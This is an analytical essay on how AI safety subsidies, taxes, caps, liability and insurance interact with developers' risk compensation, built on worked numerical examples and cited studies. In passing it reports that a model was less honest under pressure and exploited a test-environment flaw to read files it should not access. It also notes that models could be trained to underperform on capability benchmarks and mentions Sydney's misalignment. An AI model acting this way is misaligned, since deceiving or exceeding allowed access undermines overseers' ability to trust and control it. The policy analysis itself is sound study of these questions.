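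Anthropic responded this way in biology. It tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons questions. Growing scientific ability of this kind, along with concern about well-resourced attackers, led it to restrict most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5.

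The cybersecurity incidents prompted a different response. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also described changes it had made to its practices over the previous month. These changes increased safety effort, which is the opposite of crowding out, but did not lower the capability level.

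A funder can't assume that every worrying safety result will lead a developer to hold back. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. An outside tester had also seen it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity and made the model available to approved users anyway. This may have been reasonable if the problems were minor.

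Outsiders also need to see the evidence behind an evaluation for it to correct more than one company's beliefs. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

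That concern may be justified, because rivals who saw evidence that a technique makes AI research much faster would learn both of the danger and what to copy. An evaluation can therefore raise capabilities without making anyone feel safer. Redacting the evidence reduces this risk, but rivals and governments must then rely on METR's judgement.

Gyges doubts that they should, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to be a real check, and that it has no authority the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has publicly criticized Anthropic's reports, but it can't stop a release. An evaluator without that power can increase restraint only by persuading the people who have it.

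## Choosing what to subsidise

Evaluations can correct a developer's beliefs, but most safety funding aims to raise the safety level. How developers respond depends partly on whether it pays for finished research, computing power or more of a developer's own safety work.

### Free research and crowding out

Crowding out is easiest to see when capability stays fixed. In this invented example, a developer stays at C = 10 and faces a yearly hazard of 10/S. S is the developer's own safety effort plus whatever effort outsiders supply. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1,000, and each unit of its own effort costs 1 a year. It therefore minimises

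yearly cost = 1,000 × 10/S + own effort

One more unit of effort saves 10,000/S² and costs 1, so the developer stops at S = 100. If outsiders supply 40 units free of charge, it still wants a total of 100 and buys only 60. Outside effort replaces its own one for one until its own effort reaches zero:

| Outside effort | Own effort | S | Hazard if own effort had stayed at 100 | Actual hazard | Offset ratio |
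|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 7.1% | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 4% | 6.7% | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 3.3% | 5% | 0.25 |

The first 100 units buy no safety. They are in effect a gift to the developer, which can spend the money on anything, including capability. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race, such a gift makes artificial general intelligence more dangerous if there are too many competitors.

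Suppose the funder instead pays half the cost of each unit of the developer's own effort. Each further unit then costs the developer half as much, so it buys more, stopping where 10,000/S² equals 0.5, at S = 141. The hazard falls to 7.1 percent, and the subsidy costs the funder 71 units. Providing the same 71 units as free research would not have lowered the hazard, because it would only have replaced work the developer was going to pay for.

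In the worst case, outside research replaces the developer's own one for one. This can happen only if the two are perfect substitutes and the developer is already paying for such work. Outside research does not crowd out work the developer had no plans to do.

Alignment research often makes AI both safer and more useful, and companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments and foundations to fund work that reduces large-scale risks by a lot relative to how much it improves the product. Companies are likely to neglect such work because it doesn't help them compete, progress on it is hard to measure, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

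Their examples include training AI systems not to seek more power than they need, detecting when a system behaves in a new way, and deliberately building small misaligned models to study. Some reviewers disagreed with the examples. A funder with a large budget will also run out of the best projects and have to fund ones that help companies more.

Subsidies for safety research can also end up funding capability research. The two need similar skills and chips, so researchers who mainly want to advance capability can describe their work as safety and apply for the money. Guest and colleagues think this is most likely in large programmes with a broad scope or a vague definition of safety.

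### The dangerous valley

Research that isn't crowded out can still do harm if it stops too early, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley problem. A developer won't release a very unsafe system because doing so would be bad even for the developer. A very safe system is good for everyone. A system in between is safe enough for the developer to release but too dangerous for society to benefit.

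For example, suppose a system would earn its developer 10 and bring everyone else benefits worth 20. A catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and everyone else 900. The developer releases the system if the risk is below 10 percent, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 3 percent:

| Risk if released | Does the developer release it? | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain, including the developer's |
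|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | Yes | 4 | −30 |
| 2% | Yes | 8 | 10 |

A programme that cuts the risk from 12 to 6 percent leaves society worse off by 30. A second programme that cuts it to 2 percent is worth 40. The first programme therefore makes sense only if someone is likely to fund the second, or if a regulator can keep the system off the market in the meantime.

At 2 percent, catastrophe is still more likely than when the developer held the system back. The valley is defined by whether society gains on balance, so a funder who cares only about the probability of catastrophe would find that it never ends in this example.

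The same problem arises earlier, when a developer decides whether to train a model that could be dangerous even before release. It can also affect regulators and anyone else with a say in the decision. Guest and colleagues don't estimate how often real systems fall into the valley. They remain confident that funders can make alignment work very beneficial, mainly because governments can license risky systems and companies can protect their systems from theft.

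### Cheaper computing power

Governments also subsidise chips and data centres, which developers can use for safety or for performance. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power at a given price and divide it between the two. The amounts a developer uses for performance and for safety are X_p and X_s, and they produce

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

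Safety is measured as odds, so s = 4 means the developer avoids a disaster four times out of five. α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power, while A and B set their general level. The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Each developer's probability of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms all the developers.

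Suppose cheaper chips lead a developer to double both X_p and X_s. Its odds of safety are then multiplied by

2^(α − θβ)

Doubling both inputs raises the odds of avoiding disaster if θ is below α/β and lowers them if θ is above it. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds by 0.84, so a developer that starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster ends with 77 percent. At θ = 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 1.19, and the chance rises to 83 percent.

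Real developers could also change how they divide their computing power. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this and still found that, among identical developers, cheaper computing power lowers safety exactly when θ exceeds α/β. They checked this rule by solving the model at many settings but did not prove it.

Nobody knows θ for advanced AI. It is low or even negative where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as with self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get larger, which suggests that cheaper computing power might sometimes raise safety. But avoiding harmful answers in a chat is much easier than controlling a system that could cause a catastrophe, so θ could be much higher for such systems.

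### Subsidising safety computing alone

There is only one price for computing power in the paper, so it has no result on subsidising safety alone. The same equations can supply one if safety and performance have separate prices. As an illustration, take two identical developers with α and β at 0.5. A disaster costs each of them as much as winning would gain, and each starts with odds of safety of 15 to 1. Halving prices then has these effects:

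| What the subsidy makes half as expensive | Probability of disaster, θ = 1.5 | Probability of disaster, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| All computing power | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Safety computing only | 10.5% | 9.8% |

The narrower subsidy is better in both columns, and at θ = 1.5 it is useful whereas the broader one is harmful. It still causes some risk compensation. If the developers spent the same money on safety as before and left performance unchanged, the probability of disaster would fall to 8.8 percent. At θ = 1.5 they instead buy 19 percent more computing power for performance, because winning is worth more when the race is safer. The offset ratio is about 0.5 at θ = 1.5 and 0.3 at θ = 0.5.

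To pay such a subsidy, a government must be able to tell safety computing from other computing, and developers would have a reason to relabel other work as safety work. To avoid this problem, Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a discount on all computing power for developers who commit to a certain level of safety. They also summarise earlier work by Han and colleagues, in which rewarding safe development and punishing unsafe development both reduced risk under some conditions, but only punishment could hold back innovation more than was desirable.

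### Subsidising one developer

A government could also subsidise computing power for one developer but not its rivals. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a small subsidy can make disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it almost impossible.

Unless θ is low, a developer with slightly cheaper chips responds much as identical developers do when everyone's chips get cheaper. Its performance grows faster than safety can keep up. As the subsidy grows, its rivals eventually fall so far behind that they can hardly compete. The favoured developer then no longer needs more performance to win, so it can use its cheap computing power for safety.

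This works only because the developers compete for a fixed prize. If better performance is valuable in itself, the leader has a reason to keep improving performance after beating everyone else, and the result no longer strictly holds. The policy would also create something close to a monopoly. A government that ran out of money or political support halfway could be left with the harmful small subsidy.

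Subsidising the developer that cares most about safety can also backfire. Suppose one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. Subsidising this careful developer puts pressure on its careless rival, which sacrifices safety to keep up. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, that pressure eases, and the careful one will not give up much safety to catch up. Under many settings of the model, subsidising the careless developer is therefore safer.

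If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does, the subsidy should go to the developer that thinks it is hard, as intuition suggests. When their beliefs differ only moderately, helping the more worried developer can lower safety.

Whether to subsidise the more or the less productive developer depends on θ, which measures how much harder performance makes safety. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer does less harm than subsidising its rival, because a bigger lead somewhat reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. If every developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the less productive developer is better because it keeps that developer from skimping on safety.

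### Model providers and the firms that use them

Many companies pay a provider for access to an AI model and adapt it to their business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much the provider and the companies each spend on safety when they want only profit. In one example, competing travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies lose money when this happens but the provider doesn't, so the provider's only reason to invest in safety is that it can charge more for a safer model.

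The provider collects n units of safety data, which help every firm. Each firm can add k units of its own. The provider's data fit the firm's task less well, so they count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The firm's best choice is

k = k_m − n^ρ, or zero if n^ρ is larger than k_m

where k_m is the total amount of safety the firm wants. This is the same one-for-one crowding out as in the example of free research, but here it follows from a full model of the market.

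In the model, a subsidy's effect on safety also depends on who receives it. Suppose k_m is 100, ρ is 0.5 and the provider collects 2,500 units of data, which count as 50. Each firm adds the other 50. If a subsidy leads the provider to collect 6,400 units, which count as 80, each firm cuts its own contribution to 20, and the finished products are no safer. If a subsidy instead halves the firms' cost of collecting data, k_m rises to 141 under one plausible setting of the model. The provider then invests less, but the firms more than make up for it. A subsidy to the provider makes the products safer only when the firms have stopped investing.

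There is still a case for paying the provider, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The firms would sometimes gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, so they don't pay jointly. Tsoy suggests that a government could solve this by subsidising the provider and recovering part of the cost through taxes on everyone who benefits.

Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits. Fines for accidents and strict safety audits raise investment but lower profits, and Tsoy warns that they might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. This is a drawback for a business, but it can be an advantage to someone worried about risk compensation, because wider use is part of a higher capability level.

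Suppose a subsidy and a fine would each cut accidents per use by 20 percent. If the subsidy also makes AI profitable enough that use grows by 10 percent, total accidents fall by only 12 percent, an offset ratio of 0.4. If the fine instead reduces use by 10 percent, accidents fall by 28 percent, for a ratio of −0.4. These figures are invented, and the paper doesn't estimate how much adoption would change.

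The model covers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice. Firms lose customers over these failures, so they have a reason to prevent them. They have a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe whose victims are mostly other people, so a subsidy for that kind of safety crowds out less private effort.

### Where the extra computing power comes from

If a funder pays a frontier lab to do more safety research, the lab may not be able to get more chips for it, because labs order most of their computing power years ahead. For a while, the lab has to do the extra research on chips it would otherwise have used to serve customers or develop stronger models.

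*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources. It uses the familiar scenario in which a lab at full speed takes 18 months to surpass human experts and faces a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. A regulator can change these shares but can't let customers lose more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

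Taking chips from customers does not change when new models arrive. Taking them from capability research slows the lab down, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Customers may also wait longer for more computing power, because the lab can give them its research chips once that research is finished.

The better source therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, their share would rise from 45 to 95 percent, so delay does a lot of harm and customers should give up the chips now. If they couldn't use more than their present 45 percent, delay does little harm and capability research should contribute too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent.

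How the lab spreads its safety work over the 18 months matters much more than the source:

| How the lab provides extra safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| It provides none | 75% |
| Customers give up the same share throughout | 58% |
| Customers give up more at the start | 51% |
| Customers and capability research both contribute, mostly at the start | 50% |

The last row covers the case where customers can't use the freed chips. In the third row, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power, and its share returns to 5 percent halfway to the final capability level. What researchers learn early reduces the risk at every later stage, and customers lose less at the start because models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. The break-even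 point stays at 63.5 percent.

Where the chips come from matters more for larger programmes. Each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. If customers may lose 34.5 percent of their services, taking further chips from capability research therefore does less harm than taking them from customers, no matter how many chips customers could use later.

Capability research is also the cheaper source of computing power for extra safety research if a lab spends most of its computing power on research. In this scenario, that holds when capability research has more than 64 percent. Gan points to Anthropic's accounts, which show that paying customers received at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent is above the threshold, which suggests that extra safety research should come out of capability work. But that figure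 includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

Risk compensation cannot occur in this model because the regulator sets all three shares and the lab has no goals of its own. Racing labs that choose their own speed could respond to a grant for safety computing by taking even more chips from customers to speed up, unless the grant also limits capability research.

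### Trammell's criteria

Trammell offers some rules for choosing safety projects, on the assumption that the funder wants only to raise the probability of survival.

His main advice is to improve the safety of systems that developers will release anyway, without doing the same for stronger systems that they are holding back out of fear. This kind of safety gain does not scale, and it can even lead a developer to choose a weaker system. For example, the lone developer with k = 1 and S = 4 chooses C = 3 and has a 47 percent chance of survival. Suppose researchers make every system up to C = 1 completely safe and leave stronger ones as dangerous as before. The developer then moves down to C = 1, where it is certain to survive and its payoff is 2, which is better than the 1.89 it expects at C = 3.

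A developer with k = 0 would instead choose C = 4, because its expected payoff there is 1.47, compared with 1 from the safe system. Trammell therefore recommends this kind of work where decision-makers have a lot to lose. For safety gains that would help at every capability level, he recommends work where decision-makers have less to lose, because developers with more to lose have more restraint to give up. If Americans have more to lose than Chinese because they are richer, safety methods that scale would cause more risk compensation in American AI than in Chinese AI, though he notes that the reverse is also possible.

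Another criterion is a long lag before developers can exploit the safety gain. In the first example of backfire, a research programme would have cut the yearly hazard from 10 to 5 percent, but the developer's response raised it to 13. If the developer takes two years to respond, the programme removes 10 percentage points of cumulative hazard in that time and then adds 3 points a year, so it does net harm only more than five years after it starts. If the response takes four years, the programme remains beneficial for almost eleven. By that time, developers may have reached their capability limit or governments may have introduced a cap.

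Trammell also prefers work that developers underrate, because developers who overrate a safety gain offset more of it. Making AI safer in secret would be the extreme version, but this is rarely possible because a developer has to know about a method to use it. Being clear about a method's limits is more practical. Guest and colleagues want researchers to say whether they expect a method to keep working on more capable systems, and want outside experts to check such claims.

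In 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that was blatantly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have used existing training methods to make it behave better, but Guest and colleagues think the company's failure to do so may have been good for the world. The chatbot caused little harm and made many people aware of misalignment, whereas a quick repair might have hidden the problem with methods that would not work on stronger systems. This is a judgement about one case, and it would be a poor reason to leave dangerous faults in place.

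Trammell doesn't think risk compensation should decide the matter alone. He says there are many other reasons to work on the most capable systems, including crowding out. Developers have to make their next product safe enough to sell, so they are probably already working on its safety, and outside help may only replace their own work. Help with systems that are still years away is less likely to replace anything if few people are working on them. Developers also can't exploit that help until they can build such systems, so it does well on the criterion of a long lag, though badly on the main one.

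A funder can reduce this conflict by looking for faults in current systems that developers have no plans to fix. Work on these faults makes systems already in use safer without replacing private effort.

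## Combining a subsidy with taxes, caps and standards

Even a well-chosen subsidy targets only safety, so the developer can still offset the safety gain by increasing capability. To preserve the gain, a government needs a second instrument that targets capability, the developer's rewards or the risk itself.

### Taxing the gains from capability

A small extension of Trammell's model of a lone developer illustrates what a tax can do, though the extension is not a published result. As before, the chance of survival is exp(−C/S), a catastrophe has a value of 0, and the developer values survival at C + k. Society gets the same gains from capability but has more to lose, so it values survival at C + K, where K is larger than k.

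Suppose k is 1 and K is 10. At S = 1, the developer takes no risk, and society's expected value is 10. If a subsidy raises S to 2, the developer moves to C = 1, survival falls to 61 percent, and society's expected value becomes

0.61 × (1 + 10) = 6.7

The subsidy has reduced the value to society by a third. Further safety gains lower it to about 6.1, and it doesn't get back to 10 until S is about 17.

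Now suppose the government takes a share t of the gains from capability and sets it at

t = 1 − k/K

which is 90 percent here. The developer keeps a tenth of C, so it maximises

exp(−C/S) × (0.1 × C + 1) = 0.1 × exp(−C/S) × (C + 10)

This is one tenth of society's expected value at every capability level, so the same choice, C = S − K, is best for both the developer and society. The tax is a transfer from the developer to everyone else, so it costs society nothing.

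The developer now takes no risk until S exceeds 10. Beyond that point, a safety gain can't lower society's expected value, for the same reason that it can't make a lone developer worse off, but it can still lower survival. When S doubles from 10 to 20, the developer moves from C = 0 to C = 10, survival drops from 100 to 61 percent, and society's expected value rises from 10 to 12.1. A funder who cares about survival above everything else would want a higher tax or a cap.

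The developer pays this tax only if everyone survives, so the government never has to collect from a company that a catastrophe has destroyed. The government also doesn't need to know S or the probability of catastrophe. But it does need to know the developer's gains and the ratio of k to K, which nobody can measure well. If K were 1,000, the right tax would be 99.9 percent, and the developer would take no risk until S passed 1,000.

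Mistakes in the tax rate matter more at some safety levels than at others. Society's expected value is:

| Tax rate | S = 2 | S = 12 | S = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| 80% | 10 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

While the technology is very dangerous, any substantial tax works, because it only has to stop the developer from starting. At S = 20, a 95 percent tax still stops the developer and leaves society worse off than having no tax.

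The tax corrects the developer's incentives but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about S. If S is 12 and the developer thinks it is 24, the 90 percent tax leads it to choose C = 14 instead of 2, and the probability of survival is 31 percent. To bring C back to 2, the government would have to raise the tax to about 95.5 percent, which would require knowing the size of the developer's error. A legal cap at C = 2 would work whatever the developer believed.

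Developers that believe they are safer than their rivals are a harder case. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, such a developer has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the cost of ruin multiplied by the difference between its own chance of success and its rival's. Suppose deployment costs 1, ruin costs 10, and the developer gives itself a 90 percent chance of success and its rival 80 percent. By the paper's formula, it would deploy however little the AI was worth. If it gave its rival a 90 percent chance too, it would wait until the AI was worth at least 1.11. A subsidy that makes one company safer than its rivals could therefore lead that company to deploy sooner, even if it judges its advantage correctly.

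Rivalry can also prevent a tax from making a safety subsidy more useful. In the fixed-prize contest, two developers competing for a prize of 2 had a 61 percent chance of survival at any safety level S. A 90 percent tax on the prize raises that chance to 91 percent, because winning is worth less. But S still has no effect on survival, so the offset ratio is still 1.

### A cap, a ceiling and a standard

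A government can also limit the developer directly. It could cap capability, set a ceiling on risk or require a minimum level of safety. These rules do very different things to a safety gain. In the same illustration, with k = 1 and K = 10, S doubles from 2 to 4:

| Rule | Capability chosen | Survival | Offset ratio | Society's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety gain | 1 | 61% | – | 6.7 |
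| No rule | 3 | 47% | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Minimum safety standard of S = 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Ceiling on risk of 39% | 2 | 61% | 1 | 7.3 |
| Capability cap of C = 1 | 1 | 78% | 0 | 8.6 |

Only the cap turns the safety gain into a higher chance of survival. The standard fails because it only makes the developer use the better method, which it would gladly have done anyway, and leaves it free to go further. Under the risk ceiling, the developer goes up to the permitted risk, so the whole safety gain turns into capability.

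A standard is more useful when combined with a cap. A developer that can't raise its capability may still respond to free research by cutting its own safety effort, and a standard that fixes the level of that effort prevents this.

The cap loses its advantage once safety improves enough. At S = 40, the technology is safe enough that much more capability would be worth having, but a cap of 1 holds society's expected value to 10.7. The 39 percent ceiling allows C = 20 and gives 18.2, while having no rule gives 18.5. A government should therefore raise a cap as safety improves, but if it does so after every safety gain, developers will again offset those gains by increasing capability.

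A ceiling has the opposite problem, because a safety gain improves the chance of survival only if the government lowers the ceiling. In the example, lowering it from 39 to 22 percent has the same effect as the cap.

The AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling on the existential risk that each company may incur, for example 1 percent a month. It regards the ceiling's flexibility as an advantage, because companies can advance when they have a strong case that doing so is safe. They then have more time to use capable AI for safety research. Unlike a cap on capability, the ceiling also gives companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs.

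However, the permitted risk accumulates. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, their combined risk would reach about 40 percent in 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose the 1 percent figure because it doubts that a country acting alone could do much better.

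Over time, choosing between a ceiling and a cap means choosing whether the development dates or the danger will be uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares ceilings with rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power. With fixed shares, the productivity of safety research changes the danger but not the development dates. With a ceiling, it changes the dates. A ceiling that delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes would delay it by 25 months if research were half as productive, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

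Raising the productivity of safety research from half the assumed value to the full value brings development forward by 13 months under the ceiling, but doesn't change its timing under fixed shares. Fixed shares therefore prevent better safety technology from speeding up development, much as a cap does.

These rules can also do harm if safety research achieves nothing, because the delay they cause then only prolongs exposure to the risk. Gan finds that, in this case, minimum shares for customers and safety raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that only older models may assist AI research raises it by 16.8 points. In ten other versions of the safety technology, the minimum shares always lowered the probability, by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the older-models rule ranged from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall.

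### Who could measure capability, safety and risk

Capability is the easiest of the three to measure. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many benchmarks, including some that companies can't see in advance. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests, but the project thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by searching the company's records for signs that it was deliberate.

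Regulators could also base the rule on a model's age instead of benchmarks. In the project's example, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A safety breakthrough doesn't change a model's age, so this rule, too, would keep a company from using the breakthrough to speed up its research. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research.

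Safety is much harder to define, because most research improves both safety and capability. The project would therefore require companies to spend a share of their computing power, perhaps 25 percent, on research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the full cost and give its rivals the benefit. However, a company won't use its secret methods in work it has to publish, so the research may be less relevant to its best models. The project would start at about 5 percent, so that little harm would follow even if companies spent the whole share on capability.

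This rule still covers only safety effort, so on its own it would let companies speed up. The project pairs it with a rule that companies must use 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves about 5 percent for capability research.

A ceiling requires an estimate of the risk itself. Under the project's plan, several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average. If the assessors believed S was 8 when it was 4, a 39 percent ceiling would permit C = 4, where the true risk is 63 percent.

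Companies would press the assessors to find low risk. The project also warns that the government could use a slanted assessment to punish a company it dislikes, since nobody can prove that a judgement was biased. A false report of how many chips served customers would be easier to expose.

Few of the people and methods needed for this work are in place. OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what it would take for the plan to work. The plan's severe-risk evaluations and audits depend on testing methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't yet exist. The institute warns against repealing state laws before the federal system can function.

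A regulator also cannot simply enforce the companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors, and found that discretionary wording limited what a regulator could verify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that newer versions of the policies were fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Companies can also loosen caps they set themselves when those caps begin to constrain them, and the index urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back on pause commitments".

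One plan for filling the gap is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), under which the government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle and do most of the checking itself. The government would also accredit private verifiers. Developers would choose some of them but would also have to accept audits by others that the government assigns, which weakens a verifier's incentive to please its client.

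A tax on gains, measured by profits, would miss a developer that loses money for years while its models become more dangerous. It would also miss a model that a developer uses only for its own research, because that model brings in no revenue. The tax does look simpler, since tax authorities already measure profits.

### Rewards and penalties among rivals

Penalties can come from other developers as well as from governments. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a race in which developers can reward or punish each other. A developer that skips safety precautions moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. A careful developer can slow a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either step also slows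 the developer that takes it.

Whether to intervene depends on the risk. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large. If the chance of disaster is above 78 percent, developers that imitate successful rivals end up careful without any incentive. Between 33 and 78 percent, careless developers take over, even though society would be better off with careful ones. Below 33 percent, careless development is better for society too in the model, because the gain in speed outweighs the loss of safety.

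A safety improvement can make a penalty necessary. When the chance that careless development causes a disaster falls from 85 to 60 percent, developers switch from careful to careless behaviour, and the winner's risk rises from zero to 60 percent.

Severe punishment makes careful behaviour prevail throughout the middle range of risk, partly because it stops both the punisher and its target from making progress. But using it where the risk is low sacrifices worthwhile innovation. Han and colleagues find that rewards make development faster and safe in several scenarios.

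That result depends on their model's assumption that only skipped precautions cause disasters, so a careful developer can go as fast as it likes without adding danger. In Trammell's model, capability is dangerous in itself, so rewarding a developer with extra speed would raise the risk. This kind of reward therefore suits dangers that precautions can remove, but works poorly for a danger that grows with every advance.

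### Liability when nobody is left to pay

Liability charges a developer after the harm, so a regulator doesn't need to estimate the risk in advance. It affects the developer's choices about capability as well as safety effort, because the developer expects to pay for the harm those choices cause. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm pays at most a tenth of it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the harm is human extinction, the developer pays nothing, because no one is left to collect damages.

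*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* deals with this by having developers deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment. A developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. In a winner-takes-all race between two players, the deposit has to be twice the cost of ruin to each, because ruin would hit both. The paper accepts that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still delay unsafe deployment, and that a full deposit is realistic for severe disasters that people survive.

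The deposit may not need to be that large. The paper's formula assumes that a developer's chance of losing its deposit equals the chance that its AI fails. Under the rule the paper proposes, a developer without a certificate would lose the deposit every time. If ruin has a 10 percent chance and means a loss of 10 for each player, the certain loss of a deposit of 2 would deter as well as a 10 percent chance of losing 20. The deposit would then act as a penalty for not meeting a safety standard, and its effect would depend heavily on the certifiers. A developer that earned its certificate could still use any safety gain to deploy sooner.

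The paper's other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a contract in which the winner gives up part of its windfall, which weakens the incentive to be first. With the same costs, and a cost of 1 to deploy, its formulas imply that the loser should get a third of the prize. If ruin costs 100, the loser's share rises to 48 percent, and it never needs to exceed half. Sharing the prize doesn't require anyone to pay after a catastrophe, but the players have to trust that the winner will honour the contract.

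Insurance is a third way to make liability effective. It normally creates moral hazard, since the insurer bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite this. They can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, refuse cover or pay for safety research. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks these measures could outweigh the moral hazard for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but only if the law requires developers to buy the right kind of policy.

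The proposed mandate covers only catastrophes, because the risk of losing customers and reputation already pushes companies to prevent routine accidents. It encourages the few major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, so that each has a reason to watch the others. It also bars a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

An insurer would lower a developer's premium after a real safety gain and raise it again if the developer's AI became more capable, roughly as a corrective tax does. But the premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay, so it leaves out any harm above the policy's limit, including extinction.

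### Taxing chips to pay for safety

A tax on AI chips could discourage capability development while raising money for a safety subsidy. Jones has asked whether chips should be taxed to fund safety research.

The case for spending a lot on safety is easier to make. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

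A safety subsidy's effectiveness depends partly on risk compensation. A programme that directly removes 1 percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 a person if developers don't respond, $70,000 if the offset ratio is 0.3, and nothing as protection if the ratio is 1. A tax or cap that lowers the ratio therefore makes the subsidy more valuable.

A chip tax's effect on the risk of disaster is less clear. The tax makes computing power more expensive for both safety and performance, so it has the opposite effect to the compute subsidies that Jensen and colleagues studied. It makes disaster less likely if higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, and more likely if safety becomes only a little harder. Returning the revenue to developers as a discount on computing power for safety work would help in both cases, as long as they couldn't relabel other work as safety.

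The tax would also fall on hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses chips harmlessly. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026) quotes Brian Albrecht, who advises anyone who cares about total output to stay away from it. Bayesian Investor accepts that the costs would be significant, and had suggested the tax only to raise revenue in a fiscal emergency. Neither argument accounts for a catastrophe that less computing might prevent, but a tax limited to frontier training would provide the same protection with less waste.

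### What American policy limited in December 2026

The main national commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The White House later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire the auditors. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

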